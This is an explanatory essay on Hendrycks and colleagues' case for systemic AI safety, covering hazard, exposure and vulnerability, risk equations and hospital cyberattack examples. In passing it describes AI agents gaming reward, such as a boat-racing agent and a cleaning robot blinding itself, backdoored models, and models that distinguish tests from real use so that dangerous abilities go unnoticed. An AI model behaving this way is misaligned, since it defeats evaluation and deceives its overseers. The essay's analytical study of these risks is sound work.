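# The argument that AI safety research should reduce hazards in the systems around AI models

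## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of its work concerns the AI model itself, including whether it pursues the right goals and whether it behaves in use as it did under test. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) argued that a model's surroundings also help determine whether its use ends in catastrophe. A model runs on ordinary software, belongs to an organisation and takes instructions from people. If hackers can break into the software, or the people are making rushed decisions in a political crisis, even a model with nothing wrong with it can do enormous damage. The paper argues that machine learning researchers should therefore work on these surroundings too, and calls such work systemic safety.

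Hendrycks and colleagues set out systemic safety as one of four areas of research. They held that safety needs progress in all four, so they did not mean it to replace work on models. They did not estimate how much of the danger lies outside the model. That share probably differs a great deal between kinds of disaster, and estimating it requires terms that distinguish the parts of a disaster. Most of these terms come from the study of natural disasters and industrial accidents.

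### Models and their flaws

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules that the computer follows. A machine learning model instead learns its task from data, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*. Most leading models today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before and passes numbers on to the next. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, the model produces an output, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model does better. After a very large number of adjustments, the network can do tasks that no programmer wrote rules for. In a model that processes images, for example, the early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

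Nobody can tell what the model will do just by reading its weights. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that engineers test such a model on particular cases, which leaves gaps between those cases, and that the cause of an error is hard to locate. A short correction to the code will not make the model error-free either. So a model can have flaws that its makers have not noticed.

Some of these flaws are wrong goals. Developers often cannot write down what they want, so they have the model maximise something they can measure. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which the developers wanted an AI player to finish the race but trained it to score points. It earned a high score without finishing, while going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. Alignment is the work of getting a model to pursue the goals that its designers or users intend.

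A model can also be brittle, meaning it works in ordinary conditions and fails in rare ones. Even recognising stop signs involves rare cases. A sign may be tilted or half hidden behind a tree, and sometimes a driver should ignore one altogether, for example when a traffic officer holds it upside down or when it is printed on somebody's shirt. There are endless such cases, each too rare to appear often in the training data. An attacker can also search for or create inputs that make the model fail.

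Hidden behaviour is harder to find because the model passes its tests. An attacker can plant a "backdoor" by tampering with the training data. For example, a face-recognition lock with a backdoor could work normally except that it opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Hidden behaviour may also arise without an attacker. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

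All these are model flaws. Roughly, a flaw is a model flaw if it would still be present after the model was copied onto another company's computers in another country.

### The system around the model

A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and other machines that build, run and depend on it. The idea comes from the study of organisations. Hendrycks applies it to AI in his later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which describes how the technical and social parts of an organisation affect each other and how the organisation depends on its environment. The system around an AI model includes the computers that store it, the programs it connects to, the staff who train and watch it, and the managers who set the release date. The system also extends to competitors and regulators, and to governments that may want to use the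 model for advice or in weapons.

Much of the system around an AI model can contribute to an accident without being its obvious cause. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists several such factors, including the builders' attitude to safety (their "safety culture"), the cost of adding safety features, the safety team's resources, the judgement of leaders, and competition that tempts companies to cut corners. Alarm fatigue is another example, in which a monitoring tool raises so many false alarms that its operators stop paying attention and miss a real one. An investigator would have trouble tracing the resulting accident to a single broken part.

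Hendrycks and Mazeika distrust the search for a "root cause" because, in a complicated system, causes run in loops and add up, and safety is a property of the whole system. Engineers who study accidents in software-controlled machinery reached a similar position long before large AI models existed. Their field is called system safety, and Dobbe, in a chapter that draws lessons from it for AI, describes its core assumption as the view that design choices about the model or algorithm cannot make an AI system safe on their own, and that the analysis has to include the context of use. "Assumption" seems the right word, because decades of work on accidents in other industries support the view but do not settle how much of the danger from AI comes from the model and how much from everything else.

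### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger with the potential to harm, but it does not always pose a risk. Hendrycks notes that a shark is a hazard but poses no risk if nobody goes into the water.

Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems are within reach of a hazard. *Exposure* (2017), an entry in the official list of terms kept by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), covers people, housing, infrastructure and other tangible assets in hazard-prone areas. For a flood, this means counting the people and assets on the flood plain.

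Vulnerability is how badly a hazard harms those it reaches. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) defines it broadly to include physical, social, economic and environmental conditions, so a family's poverty can count as well as its weak roof. Security engineers also use the word for a program defect that an attacker can exploit, which is better called a "flaw" to avoid confusion.

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate these terms in a footnote with the example of a wet floor, which is the hazard. A fan reduces the hazard by drying the floor faster. A warning sign reduces people's exposure if they heed it and stay off the wet patch. Young adults are physically less vulnerable than old people, so a young adult who slips will probably get up again, while an old person might break a hip.

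Each of these represents one of the paper's research areas. The fan represents systemic safety. The sign represents monitoring, which is research on detecting misuse, odd behaviour and hidden functions in time for people to avoid them. The young adult represents robustness, which is research on models that withstand rare events and deliberate attacks. The fourth area, alignment, aims to make the model itself less hazardous. The footnote has no example of alignment, but a rougher tile that stays safe to walk on when wet would fit.

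The scheme is helpful but less precise than it looks. The fan and the rough tile both reduce the hazard, and they differ only in whether the remedy is in the room or in the floor. A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika broadened systemic safety to include reducing exposure and vulnerability as well as hazard. This seems right, since a warning sign and the person who puts it out are also part of the floor's surroundings.

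In the wet floor example, the vulnerable party is a person. In robustness research, it is usually the model, because an attacker can fool it or an unusual situation can cause it to make mistakes. In disaster research, "vulnerable" describes the people and places that suffer the harm, or their assets and systems. A hospital that cannot treat patients once its computers go down is vulnerable in this sense, however robust the model that attacked or failed it. The disaster research sense is more useful than the robustness sense for judging how much a model's surroundings matter.

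Hendrycks analyses the slippery floor example in more detail in the textbook. He splits the hazard into how likely a person walking on the floor is to slip and how much damage the fall itself does, which is greater on marble than on carpet. Exposure grows with the number of people who cross the floor and how long it stays slippery. If time counts towards exposure, the fan reduces exposure, whereas in the 2021 footnote it reduced the hazard. The boundaries between the factors are partly a matter of convention, so it is often not worth disputing which factor a measure belongs to, provided everyone agrees that the measure works.

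The textbook also includes the ability to cope, which is the capacity to respond to and recover from harm once it has begun. In the example of the fall, good medical care helps the victim recover sooner.

One reason to separate the factors is that different people control them. *Risk Decomposition*, a page of exercises on the textbook's website, uses the example of an icy road. Grit on the road reduces the hazard, driving only when it is essential reduces exposure, and seat belts and other safety features reduce vulnerability. Whoever maintains the road normally handles the grit, the driver decides whether to stay at home, and the manufacturer determines the car's safety features. An inquiry into only why the road was icy would therefore produce no recommendations for the driver or the manufacturer.

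### Inherent and systemic hazards

Hazards also differ in where they come from. Hendrycks and Mazeika define an inherent hazard as one that a system characteristically poses, such as the dangerous materials in a chemical plant. A systemic hazard comes from the broader sociotechnical system, for example from poor management of the plant or carelessness about safety among its staff.

For AI, the standard example of an inherent hazard is a wrong goal. Suppose a company trains a model to choose videos that keep people watching for as long as possible. The model may do this by leading some of them deeper into conspiracy theories, which Hendrycks and Mazeika cite as something that has already happened with well-intentioned objectives. The hazard lies in what the model maximises. For a systemic hazard, suppose instead that a model has good goals but runs on badly secured computers, and a hacker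 gains control of it and directs it to do harm. The test of copying the model elsewhere tells the two apart. The video model would still be hazardous if another company ran it, but moving the other model to secure computers would leave the hazard behind.

The test identifies where a hazard is, but not how it arose. Inherent hazards can have causes in the model's surroundings, so looking at causes makes the distinction between inherent and systemic hazards less clear. For example, the company probably chose watch time as the goal because it is easy to measure and brings in money, and those reasons come from the company and its market. A supporter of systemic safety could fairly claim some inherent hazards as part of the subject. But classifying hazards by location and treating their causes separately is more informative than counting every flaw in a model as systemic because some person or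 institution put it there.

Hendrycks and Mazeika call a hazard a threat if it comes with intent to exploit a vulnerability, as a hacker does. Unlike ice, which doesn't seek out drivers with worn tyres, a threat looks for vulnerabilities, so it may find a way around a measure that would have been good enough against an accident.

"Systemic" has other meanings in writing about AI. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for the effects of widespread use of AI across society, such as job losses. They note that the EU's AI Act uses the term for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Hendrycks and Mazeika, by contrast, call a hazard systemic because of where the danger comes from, so a systemic hazard could be quite small.

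### How to read a case

These terms help test whether the argument holds for a particular disaster or near miss. The five cases considered here are cyclones, false alarms of nuclear attack, faulty products released under pressure, the surge in software flaws in 2026, and an AI that works against its overseers. For each, we can ask what the hazard was, who was exposed to it, what made those people vulnerable, and which of these factors somebody could have reduced with the means they had.

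The last question must be answered separately, because the main cause of the harm may be something nobody could change. Hendrycks gives the example of a virus. We may be unable to make the virus less virulent, but masks and smaller gatherings reduce exposure, and vaccination reduces vulnerability. Such cases support the 2021 argument, because people could reduce the harm without changing the dangerous thing itself. A case counts against the argument if only a change to the dangerous thing would have prevented the harm.

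## The 2021 paper that made the argument

Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt at the University of California, Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini at Google and John Schulman at OpenAI wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* as a list of work for other machine learning researchers to take up. They explain why each problem matters and suggest projects that somebody could start within a few years. They argue for working on the systems around a model only in the fifth section, which is about two pages long, and they leave some steps of the argument unstated.

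### The argument step by step

Hendrycks and colleagues do not number their premises, but the argument comes to roughly this:

1. AI models run alongside ordinary software, and institutions decide how to use them.
2. If the software is insecure or the institutions are in turmoil, the models are more likely to fail or to serve the wrong ends.
3. These hazards can decide whether a model causes harm, even if the model itself is reliable.
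4. Machine learning can reduce some of these hazards.
5. So machine learning researchers should consider working on them.

The first premise is hard to dispute. A model cannot run without other software, and somebody has to choose what to use it for.

The second premise covers two different mechanisms. Insecure software is dangerous mainly because attackers can exploit it. Institutions can fail without an attacker, as when leaders in a crisis misread each other and give a dependable machine a terrible order. The paper's analogy for this is nuclear weapons in the Cold War.

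The third premise needs evidence from actual cases, but one convincing case would be enough to show that surroundings can be decisive. The fourth was mostly a prediction in 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that very little research existed on deep learning for cybersecurity, and they called their own proposals on decision-making speculative.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the four premises. Even if a hazard is serious and reducible, working on it can be a poor use of a particular researcher's time if that researcher could do more good by working on alignment, or if a security engineer would do the job better. The argument needs another premise about where machine learning researchers are most useful. Hendrycks and colleagues partly supply one by pointing out that their readers have relevant skills and that few people had started this work, and in an appendix they rate each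 problem's importance, neglectedness and tractability. They also say only that researchers "should consider" using their skills this way.

### Cybersecurity

The part on cybersecurity describes two worries. The first is that attackers will reach AI models through the ordinary software around them, and might take control of a model that acts on its own or steal one that its makers wanted to keep private. The second is that attackers will use AI models to break into other computer systems. Hacking took specialised skills in 2021, and Hendrycks and colleagues expected that a model with extra training in hacking could sharply reduce the skill needed. Attacks might become more frequent, faster and harder to notice, and some could destroy physical infrastructure such as power grids. Much of computer security consists of making attacks require a lot of effort, which stops working if attackers can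 choose from many that require almost none.

Of the two worries, only the one about attacks on AI models fits the argument as set out above. In the other, the model is the source of danger and its surroundings suffer the harm. For example, a hacker could use an AI model to take control of a power company's computers, even if the company uses no AI itself. Better security at the company would make society less vulnerable to AI. That is a good reason to work on security, but it is different from protecting a well-behaved model from its surroundings. The two worries probably appear together because the same defensive tools help with both.

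Hendrycks and colleagues suggest specific tools. A model could learn to detect intruders, or people impersonating legitimate users. It could read code for flaws, or feed a program unexpected inputs to see whether it breaks. It could also detect malicious software that its makers have disguised, and programs that send data over a network when they should not. Another tool would predict the next phase of an attack. Researchers could judge it by how early its warnings came, how many were false alarms, how many attacks it missed and how well it explained its predictions. The most ambitious proposal is for models that fix flaws as well as find them.

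They also recommend that researchers stick to clearly defensive techniques, but this is difficult even with the techniques they list. A tool that finds flaws in code is just as useful to an attacker, at least until someone fixes the flaw, so whether it is defensive depends on who uses it first and how quickly fixes follow.

### Informed decision-making

The other direction is meant to help the people in charge of AI models make better decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues propose two kinds of AI tool for political leaders and military command centres.

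One would forecast events, as human forecasters do when they assign probabilities to, say, an epidemic or a border conflict in the next few months or years. Others score them on accuracy and on calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. A model could take in more information than a person and might be less partisan. To test such a model, researchers could have it predict turning points in history using only data from before they happened. This is hard because later text in the model's training data could reveal the outcome.

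The other tool would raise questions that nobody had thought to ask. It might find similar situations in the past and report how often they ended badly. Later versions could identify who has a stake in a decision, suggest options and point out trade-offs. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that good advice would correct misperceptions and make rash decisions and accidental escalation less likely.

The paper acknowledges that leaders may rely too heavily on a forecast, and that a badly presented one may encourage them to take risks. This remedy also adds another AI model to the system. If that model has a wrong goal or some hidden behaviour, leaders will be using a flawed adviser during a crisis. This part of systemic safety therefore depends on progress in alignment and monitoring, and cannot replace them.

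### What the authors left out on purpose

Hendrycks and colleagues say their two directions are not an exhaustive list. They mention that tools to help regulators audit AI companies could become part of the field and that using machine learning to help people cooperate "may emerge" as a research area, but they develop neither idea. They regard policy and governance work as integral to safe use of AI and accept that technical fixes for social problems have limitations. They cover only empirical machine learning research because they expect most of their readers to be machine learning researchers.

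So the choice of directions reflects who the readers were, not a judgement that cybersecurity tools and forecasting models are the best ways to make a model's surroundings safer. A lawyer could accept the first three premises and conclude that the world needs better liability rules without contradicting the paper. The strategy sketched in the appendix includes agreed standards for developing and using AI, and partnerships between universities, companies and governments.

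The choice of readers explains less well why the section on surroundings has no research direction aimed at competitive pressure, apart from the remark about auditing. In their introduction, Hendrycks and colleagues name competitive pressure as one of the main sources of hazards, with Boeing's 737 MAX as the example, and it is a clear case of danger from a product's surroundings. Their more general answer is that a larger safety research community could make safety cheaper, so that companies have less reason to skimp on it and regulators can demand more.

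### The author's gloss and the change of name

Hendrycks explained some of these choices in the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest for people who work on AI safety. He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety problems, and thought talk of superhuman AI would put most of them off. So he and his co-authors avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) and only hinted at risks to humanity's survival.

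Hendrycks was blunter in the Alignment Newsletter than in the paper, which mildly notes that some AI systems may be unsuitable for proliferation and will need secure computers. In the newsletter, he wrote that ordinary software flaws could let powerful models spread, and that this might be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons. He described the paper's section on surroundings as technical research for reducing "governance" risks, and the work on decision-making as a way to keep leaders from acting on gut reactions in a crisis. His message to readers who worried mainly about global turbulence was that there was still technical work to do.

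In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues called this field "External Safety" and described it as reducing hazards in deployment, when people are using a model. By the middle of 2022 they had renamed it "Systemic Safety", but its two research directions stayed the same.

The new name is better because "external" in the old one implies that the model is the real system and everything else is outside it, which is the opposite of the sociotechnical view. The old name also went with an incomplete account of risk. In an earlier version of the wet-floor footnote, the other three areas each helped reduce risk, but the fourth had no role because the example didn't include a fan. The later version added the fan, and with it the idea of a hazard that comes from the surroundings. Hendrycks and Mazeika distinguished inherent from systemic hazards in the same year, so the new name probably came from the same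 line of thinking.

### Four scopes of risk

Hendrycks and colleagues also sorted risks by who or what might fail, which helps show what systemic safety is for. They adapted this scheme from the US Department of Defense's 2001 *Quadrennial Defense Review Report*, a review of military strategy. The report covered four kinds of risk: failing to recruit, train and keep enough good people ("force management" risk), failing to achieve the Department's aims in a near-term conflict ("operational" risk), being unprepared for later challenges, and running the Department poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues replaced force management with the reliability of an individual AI model.

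In the appendix they mark which of these risks each research problem directly reduces. For the two systemic problems, the marks are as follows.

| Scope | What might fail | Cybersecurity | Informed decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML system | A single model, in the near term | Yes | No |
| Operational | An organisation's ability to run a model safely | Yes | Yes |
| Institutional and societal | The ability of institutions that shape AI to act efficiently, prudently and with good information | Yes | Yes |
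| Future | Any of the above, in the longer term | Yes | Yes |

The blank for decision-making makes sense because wiser leaders do not make today's models more reliable. Only cybersecurity and one alignment problem, avoiding unintended consequences, have all four marks.

The last row of the table is less informative than the others because it repeats the first three scopes at a later date, and all twelve problems in the paper have a mark there. Systemic safety stands out in the institutional row. Only five of the twelve problems have a mark in that row: both systemic ones and three from alignment, which concern what people value and the side effects of pursuing it. No robustness or monitoring problem has one. This supports the view that a programme limited to testing and monitoring models better would leave a kind of risk untouched. But a mark records only that a problem directly reduces a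 risk, not by how much.

### Layers with holes

Hendrycks and colleagues use the Swiss cheese model, familiar from accident research, to show how the four research areas fit together. Each area is a layer of defence, pictured as a slice of cheese whose holes are its weaknesses. A hazard that gets through a hole in one slice will usually be stopped by the next, so harm occurs only when the holes line up.

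Layers are attractive because together they can stop far more hazards than one layer alone. Suppose each of the four misses one hazard in ten. If the misses are independent, only one hazard in ten thousand gets through all four. But if one underlying cause, such as extreme time pressure at a company, makes all four miss the same hazards, as many as one in ten get through, and the extra three layers add no protection.

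"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" calls the picture highly simplified and describes the four problems as interdependent. Anomaly detection, for example, helps to catch both models that game their goals and suspicious activity on a network, so progress in one area helps another. Dependence can also do harm. The hurried company may cut the time for testing, ignore the monitoring tool's alarms and put off security repairs, all for the same reason. If such common causes are frequent, the surroundings are more than one slice among four, because they also affect how many holes the other slices have. This is a better argument for systemic safety than the picture provides, but it applies mainly to management and competition, and much less to the two directions that the paper develops.

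### What was new compared with 2016

The earlier paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had a narrower scope. It deals with accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when developers specify the wrong objective, are not careful enough about the learning process or make other mistakes in building the system. Steinhardt and Schulman co-wrote both papers.

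Amodei and colleagues illustrate their five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The robot might knock over a vase because that gets the job done faster. It might switch off its vision so that it finds no mess. Its owners cannot answer a question about every object on the floor, so it has to learn from occasional advice what to throw away. While trying out new ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Habits that are safe in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor. All five problems call for changes to the robot or the way it learns, but a robot without any of them would still be dangerous if a stranger could log in to the computer that steers it.

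Amodei and colleagues did consider problems of this sort. They wrote that they strongly supported work on security, economics and policy, and near the end they listed these among related problems of "both urgency and great promise". They also separated attacks on an AI system from attacks that a criminal carries out with one, much as the 2021 paper does. Their example of an attack on a system, however, is a criminal who fools a face-recognition program, which involves a flaw in the model itself. They gave no example of an attacker who gets in through the ordinary software around the model.

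People already knew that security and politics mattered, but the 2021 paper treated them as subjects that machine learning safety researchers could work on, rather than as neighbouring fields. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) presents the 2021 paper as a complement to the 2016 one, with a wider scope that includes monitoring and systemic effects.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) also criticizes the older boundary, but on different grounds. It matches three of the five problems with real cases and looks for what the 2016 framework fails to address. When it quotes the framework's plan to sort problems by where in the process things went wrong, it inserts the words "technical AI design" before "process". The insertion is fair, because a scheme that sorts failures by stage of technical design has no category for a manager who overrules the engineers.

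### What was new compared with the structural view

The idea that AI disasters may be caused by a model's surroundings also predates 2021. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to dividing risks into accidents and misuse. They argued that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, either a system that misbehaved or a person who abused it, when the chain of causes is often much longer. They proposed a "structural" perspective, which considers the incentives and environment that people act in. After an avalanche, they suggested, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

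Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them. But their timetables interlocked, so a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a large war, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

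They also describe a case involving AI, in which a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad next to competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

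The Uber case supports the third premise of the 2021 argument fairly well. A car with the same vision system and a working brake would probably not have killed anyone, so decisions about the system around the model determined the outcome. But the case also shows how narrow the paper's programme is. Better cybersecurity would not have helped, because Uber's computers were not under attack, and neither would a forecasting tool for political leaders. An auditor with the power to inspect the car's settings might have helped, and auditing is one of the ideas that Hendrycks and colleagues mention without developing.

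Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed that social scientists and historians join the engineers and ethicists already working on AI policy, and that countries develop shared norms and institutions. Legislatures and courts can change the incentives for everyone within a country at once, but no authority can do the same between countries. A government that worries about accidents with autonomous weapons may therefore build them anyway if it expects a rival to. Machine learning researchers seem to have little to contribute to solving that problem, except perhaps a way to check that the other side keeps its word.

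Their view is also broader because they ask how AI changes the environment as well as how the environment changes the use of AI. For instance, AI might help one country track another's missile submarines. The second country could then fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike early in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI system. Of the 2021 proposals, the work on AI-assisted hacking comes closest to this concern.

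The contribution of Hendrycks and colleagues was therefore mostly practical. They took one part of the structural view, the influence of surroundings on AI, and picked out pieces that researchers could turn into datasets and experiments. This made the subject accessible to a large group of technically skilled people who had little reason to read an article about norms, but it left out most of the incentives that interested Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

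### How strong the claim is

Hendrycks and colleagues make cautious claims about how much a model's surroundings matter. They write that the context "can influence" how people handle AI systems, that systems are "more likely" to fail in an insecure or turbulent context, and that hazards in the context "may decisively" cause failure. They do not say that the surroundings matter as much as the model's flaws. In their appendix, they list five general hazards and then give turbulence as an example of something the list omits.

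The paper makes its strongest statement in its conclusion, that safety requires research on all four problems. The supporting argument starts with a model that has the right goals and lists what could still go wrong. A rare event might lead the model to pursue the wrong goal, or attackers might fool it or break into the software it runs on. This is a good argument that alignment is not enough, but it does not show that the other three areas matter equally. The list also leaves out bad decisions by leaders, so it supports the cybersecurity half of systemic safety more than the half about improving those decisions.

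"Decisive" is also a weaker word than it sounds, because several things can be decisive in the same accident. Suppose that, out of a hundred accidents, better models would have prevented ninety and better surroundings thirty. Models were then decisive three times as often as surroundings, and in at least twenty accidents either improvement would have been enough. The claim that surroundings "may decisively" cause failures would be just as true if the numbers were reversed, so it doesn't show which improvement would prevent more accidents.

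The modest claim is therefore easy to support, since one well-documented disaster would establish it, but it does not settle much. Anyone who wants to move researchers from alignment to cybersecurity needs something stronger, such as an estimate of how much harm an additional researcher would prevent in each field. Hendrycks and colleagues offer only ratings, which they call a rough sketch.

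## The risk equation applied to AI

Estimating how much harm an extra researcher would prevent in each field requires some way to combine the parts of a risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika use a formula from disaster research:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" here covers both a hazard's severity and its prevalence. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation "notional" and warn that the "×" in it "merely indicates interaction", so doubling the exposure doesn't necessarily double the risk. In one of their examples, the owners of a chemical plant that might leak can use less dangerous chemicals (hazard), build it far from towns (exposure) or give the workers protective clothing (vulnerability). In another, a company whose outside suppliers might leak its data can choose suppliers it trusts more (hazard), keep them out of certain rooms (exposure) or encrypt the data (vulnerability).

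A longer version divides by the ability to cope:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability ÷ Ability to cope

Both versions describe one hazard at a time. To combine several, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest weighting each by its probability, and Hendrycks writes this out in his 2024 textbook:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

Here h is a hazardous event, P(h) is its probability, and Σ means adding up the product for every event. The 2022 version already includes prevalence in the hazard, so anyone who then weights by probability may count the same thing twice. Splitting "Hazard" into probability and severity removes this ambiguity. Hendrycks adds that even this equation is not meant to be mathematically rigorous.

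Severity's place in the equation has changed between versions. In their 2021 footnote, Hendrycks and colleagues expressed the equation in words as a hazard's prevalence times the amount of exposure times the hazard's "deleterious effect". The last factor combines how dangerous the hazard is with how fragile its victims are.

Adding risks across hazards matters more to the 2021 argument than multiplying the factors within each risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI model causes 6 units of harm a year on average through a wrong goal, 3 because hackers steal it and 1 because its users give rash orders in a crisis. Perfect alignment would remove the 6 and leave 4. If there were only one hazard, reducing it to zero would reduce the total risk to zero, however bad the surroundings were. So the claim that a well-aligned model can still lead to catastrophe depends on there being several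 hazards, some of which do not come from the model.

### Which research reduces which factor

Hendrycks and Mazeika pair robustness with vulnerability, monitoring with exposure, and alignment with inherent hazards, as in the wet-floor example. They don't pair systemic safety with a single factor, and it can reduce all three.

Systemic safety includes reducing all three factors in the risk that criminals steal a powerful model. A company can reduce its exposure by keeping copies on fewer computers, and its vulnerability by encrypting them. Reducing the hazard, which is the number and ability of the thieves, is mostly a job for police and diplomats.

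The matching is loose, because one tool can affect several factors. Hendrycks and Mazeika use anomaly detection, software that notices unusual behaviour, as a running example. It identifies hazards and reduces an operator's exposure to them. It can also trigger a fail-safe that limits the damage, and a better detector causes less alarm fatigue. The matching is even looser in Hendrycks's textbook, which lists more accurate training goals as a way to reduce vulnerability, although setting better goals is alignment work and would fall under hazard in the 2022 paper. The matching is a reasonable guide to which factor each area mainly affects, but I would not use it to divide a budget.

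### A worked example

Suppose that criminals attack a country's hospitals 200 times a year. Half of the attacks reach a hospital's network, and a tenth of those shut the hospital down. If "×" means ordinary multiplication, the result is:

200 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 10 shutdowns a year

The 200 attacks are the hazard, the half is the exposure, and the tenth is the vulnerability. To keep the example simple, every shutdown does the same amount of harm.

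Halving any one of the three factors leaves 5 shutdowns, even though the exposure is a half and the vulnerability only a tenth. The choice between them therefore depends on how much each halving costs. Suppose halving the attacks takes a £50 million police operation, halving the exposure takes £20 million to move equipment off the internet, and halving the vulnerability takes £5 million of software repairs. The repairs cost £1 million for each shutdown they prevent, compared with £10 million for the police operation. The country should start with the repairs, even if the criminals are entirely to blame.

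After the repairs, only 5 shutdowns remain, so halving the number again by taking equipment off the internet prevents 2.5. This raises the cost of that measure from £4 million to £8 million per shutdown prevented. Reducing one factor makes work on the others less valuable. The same is true in AI safety where alignment and systemic safety reduce the same risk, but not where they address separate hazards that add up.

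If the country does all three, 1.25 shutdowns remain, so together the measures have prevented 8.75. The repairs prevented 5 of these if we count their effect first and 1.25 if we count it last, and neither order is more correct. For the same reason, nobody can say what share of a risk comes from the surroundings when the model and its surroundings are factors multiplied together. We can only ask what a particular change would prevent if everything else stayed the same.

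Percentages can also mislead. If 100 attacks reach hospitals and the share repelled rises from 50 to 90 per cent, shutdowns fall from 50 to 10, a fivefold improvement. Going from 90 to 99 per cent adds fewer percentage points but cuts shutdowns from 10 to 1, a tenfold improvement. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90 per cent is one nine and 99 per cent is two. Each extra nine divides failures by ten, and halving them adds about 0.3 nines.

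### When one factor changes another

All of this assumes that changing one factor leaves the others unchanged, but attackers may react in ways that change them. The table shows what the repairs achieve under three possible reactions.

| Case | Attacks | Share reaching a network | Share of those succeeding | Shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repairs | 200 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 10 |
| Attackers carry on as before | 200 | 1/2 | 1/20 | 5 |
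| Attackers double their attempts | 400 | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 |
| A quarter of the attacks stop | 150 | 1/2 | 1/20 | 3.75 |

If attackers double their attempts, the entire gain is lost. Criminals who need a certain income might well do this, particularly if AI makes attacks almost free to launch. But Hendrycks and Mazeika expect adversaries to be less likely to try when better defences raise the cost of an attack, in which case the equation understates the value of the repairs. Deterrence seems more likely when each attack takes months of skilled work. Even then, some of the attackers may have moved on to schools, which would appear as a reduction in risk in a calculation that covers only hospitals.

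In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate the risk of AI-assisted hacking from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. They acknowledge that they leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier targets would probably attract more attackers. Suppose AI doubles the chance of success in the hospital example, from a tenth to a fifth. With 200 attacks, shutdowns rise from 10 to 20. If the easier targets also attract another 100 attacks, shutdowns rise to 30.

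Factors can also get worse together without anybody reacting to a defence. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) has a similar formula for AI agents in finance, which carry out tasks on their own. It multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", meaning the records, accounts, systems or money that the action can reach. A capable attacker deletes logs and races against the people repairing the damage, so the biggest losses are also the hardest to undo. The attacker may also activate unused permissions, so exposure during an attack is greater than it looked on an ordinary day. Past frequencies are a poor guide to the future because attackers work to make them out of date.

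Multiplying average exposure by average vulnerability misses this kind of link. Suppose that in half of all years, 25 per cent of the attacks reach a hospital and 5 per cent of those succeed, causing 2.5 shutdowns a year. In the other years, 75 per cent reach a hospital and 15 per cent of those succeed, causing 22.5. The average exposure is still 50 per cent and the average vulnerability still 10 per cent, but the average number of shutdowns is now 12.5 a year, not 10.

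Simple multiplication also becomes inaccurate when an AI agent takes many steps. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* uses a hazard per step, so risk builds up as the agent does more on its own. If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an accident, independently of the others, the chance of at least one accident is about 10 per cent over 100 steps and 63 per cent over 1,000. Multiplying 0.1 per cent by the number of steps approximates this chance well only when the result is small. It gives 100 per cent for 1,000 steps and an impossible 200 per cent for 2,000.

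### When failures share a cause

In the hospital example, 100 attacks a year get through to a network. If each one reaches a different hospital and the hospitals' defences fail independently, most years will have about 10 shutdowns, and only about one year in 500 will have 20 or more.

Now suppose all the hospitals run the same program, and in one year out of ten the attackers know of a flaw in it. All 100 attacks succeed in that year, and none succeed in the other nine. The average is still 10 shutdowns a year, and every number in the equation is the same as before, but once a decade 100 hospitals shut down at once.

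The shared flaw is much worse, because the ability to cope depends on how many failures arrive together. Suppose the country has enough engineers to restore 20 hospitals quickly, at 1 unit of harm each, and each further shutdown causes 10 units because patients have nowhere else to go. Independent failures then cause about 10 units of harm a year, while the shared flaw causes 820 units once every ten years, or 82 a year on average. An analyst who treated the ability to cope as a fixed number to divide by would miss most of this difference.

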